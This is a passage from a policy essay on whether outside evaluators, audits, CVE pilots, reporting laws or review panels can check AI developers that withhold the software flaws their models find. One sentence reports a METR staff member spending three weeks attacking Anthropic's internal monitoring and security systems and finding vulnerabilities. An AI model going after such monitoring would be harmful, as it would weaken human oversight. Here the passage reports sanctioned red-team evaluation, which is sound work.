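Checking for what the ledger leaves out requires access to the company's private records. The six outside firms that triage Anthropic's findings see some of those records. They are a good check on the quality of reports because they can catch false alarms and inflated severity ratings. But Anthropic engages the firms and decides what to send them, and by November they had reviewed only 17% of its candidates, so they are a poor check on whether the company is hiding anything.

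Evaluators embedded in a company could see information it doesn't publish. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

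Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material.

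Those rights would be useful in an investigation of withheld flaws. METR could report, without naming the software, that Anthropic had known of a critical flaw for six months and had no good reason for the delay. But readers would have to trust METR's judgment of the reason. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a flaw that is kept secret from them.

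Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

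The point about authority is the strongest, because METR works only by invitation, without a bank examiner's legal authority. The evidence on independence is more mixed. Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it access to their models. These ties haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome results. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

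### Auditing the withheld findings

An audit of withheld findings would need to be narrower and more detailed than a general risk assessment. The auditor would compare the records of what the model found with the ledger, then ask why any serious flaws remained unreported.

Random sampling would be a poor way to find flaws that a company is deliberately slow to report. Suppose a company has 4,147 confirmed but unreported flaws and is deliberately delaying its reports on five of them. An auditor who examines *n* flaws at random has about a 1 − (1 − *n*/4,147)^5 chance of picking at least one of the five. Examining 200 flaws gives a 22% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 1,870, almost half the list. Even then, the auditor would have to recognize the delay as deliberate. The auditor would do better to start with the oldest and most serious flaws, and with those in products that one of the company's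 defense customers might want to attack.

The main drawbacks of an audit are that it would require skilled people, who are already scarce, and would create one more place from which a thief could steal the list. The auditor could reduce the risk of theft by reading the findings only on the company's own computers. But the company would control those computers, so the auditor would need an independent way to confirm that the records were complete.

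### Proposals for shared rules

The Comcast employees propose a public system they call Responsible Advanced Access, modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It would set out who qualifies for early access to a powerful model, in what order they get it, what they must do in return, who coordinates the process and what happens to anyone who misuses the access. Existing bodies such as NIST and industry councils would run it without a new licensing law. Infrastructure companies would have to pay for more repairs sooner, and developers for more security and oversight. The employees suggest that governments may need to help pay. Comcast runs communications networks and would probably qualify for access, so it has an interest in the outcome. The rules would reduce favoritism, but they wouldn't reveal flaws that a developer kept to itself.

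*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* goes further, proposing that governments license the largest training runs and let regulators test models before release and block any that pose an unacceptable risk. Laws in California and New York require developers to disclose information about their models but don't let officials stop a release. Another Just Security article argues that safeguards are unlikely to be consistent or verifiable if they are left to the companies.

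A power to block releases would make defenders as well as attackers wait for the model, and regulators would need experts able to test it. It would also miss much of the problem, because under the proposal the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, but Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses with models they had not released.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which AI developers could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find. For each finding, a developer would need human validation, reproducible evidence and, where feasible, a suggested fix. It couldn't number flaws in the products of a vendor that does its own numbering. For other software, it could publish a catalog entry after 72 hours if no other authorized body had done so.

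Three days is very little time for a volunteer, although the rules also require developers to notify maintainers first and to avoid exposing unpatched flaws unnecessarily. Most of the burden falls on the developer, which seems fair. The rules apply only to flaws that a developer is ready to publish, so they don't cover the ones it keeps undisclosed.

### Handover, reporting duties and a review panel

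A developer could give up control by handing every confirmed flaw to a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC. As with Gold Eagle, the coordinator may not have enough analysts and would become a target for thieves. A safer version would give the coordinator only a hash, a date and the project's name at first. The coordinator could then ask the maintainer whether a report had arrived, and demand the details from the developer if it hadn't. This would catch a delayed report but not a flaw the developer never registered.

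Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an arrangement, begun in 2025, through which AI developers share information on matters such as possible attackers and AI models' dangerous capabilities. Extending it to flaws in other people's software could reduce duplicate reports, but it would also give several competitors the same secrets without including the software's maintainers or the public.

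Mandatory reporting would cover companies that don't report voluntarily. A law could require each large developer to report how many confirmed flaws it hasn't disclosed, how serious they are and how long it has known of them. It need not copy China's two-day rule, which gives an intelligence agency a possible source of exploits. Reporting these figures would add little work for Anthropic, which already publishes many of them, while OpenAI and Google would have to count and report what they now keep private. The totals wouldn't show which flaws a company was slow to disclose, but they would reveal a growing backlog. A company would also risk more by lying to a regulator than by missing a voluntary target.

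The last possibility is a review panel for companies, modeled on the government's vulnerabilities equities process. Soghoian's argument that outsiders should have a say in government secrecy also applies to a company if it or its customers might benefit from keeping a vulnerability secret. The panel could include a software maintainer and an independent cryptographer, presume that the company will report vulnerabilities to the affected software's maintainer, and require a written reason and an end date for any delay.

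Such a panel couldn't review every finding, since 4,147 flaws at an hour each would take it about two years of full-time work. It would make more sense for it to review only attacks on encryption and any serious flaw the company wanted to withhold. Its members would need protection from pressure and a duty to keep secrets, preferably without security clearances that would bind them to the government.
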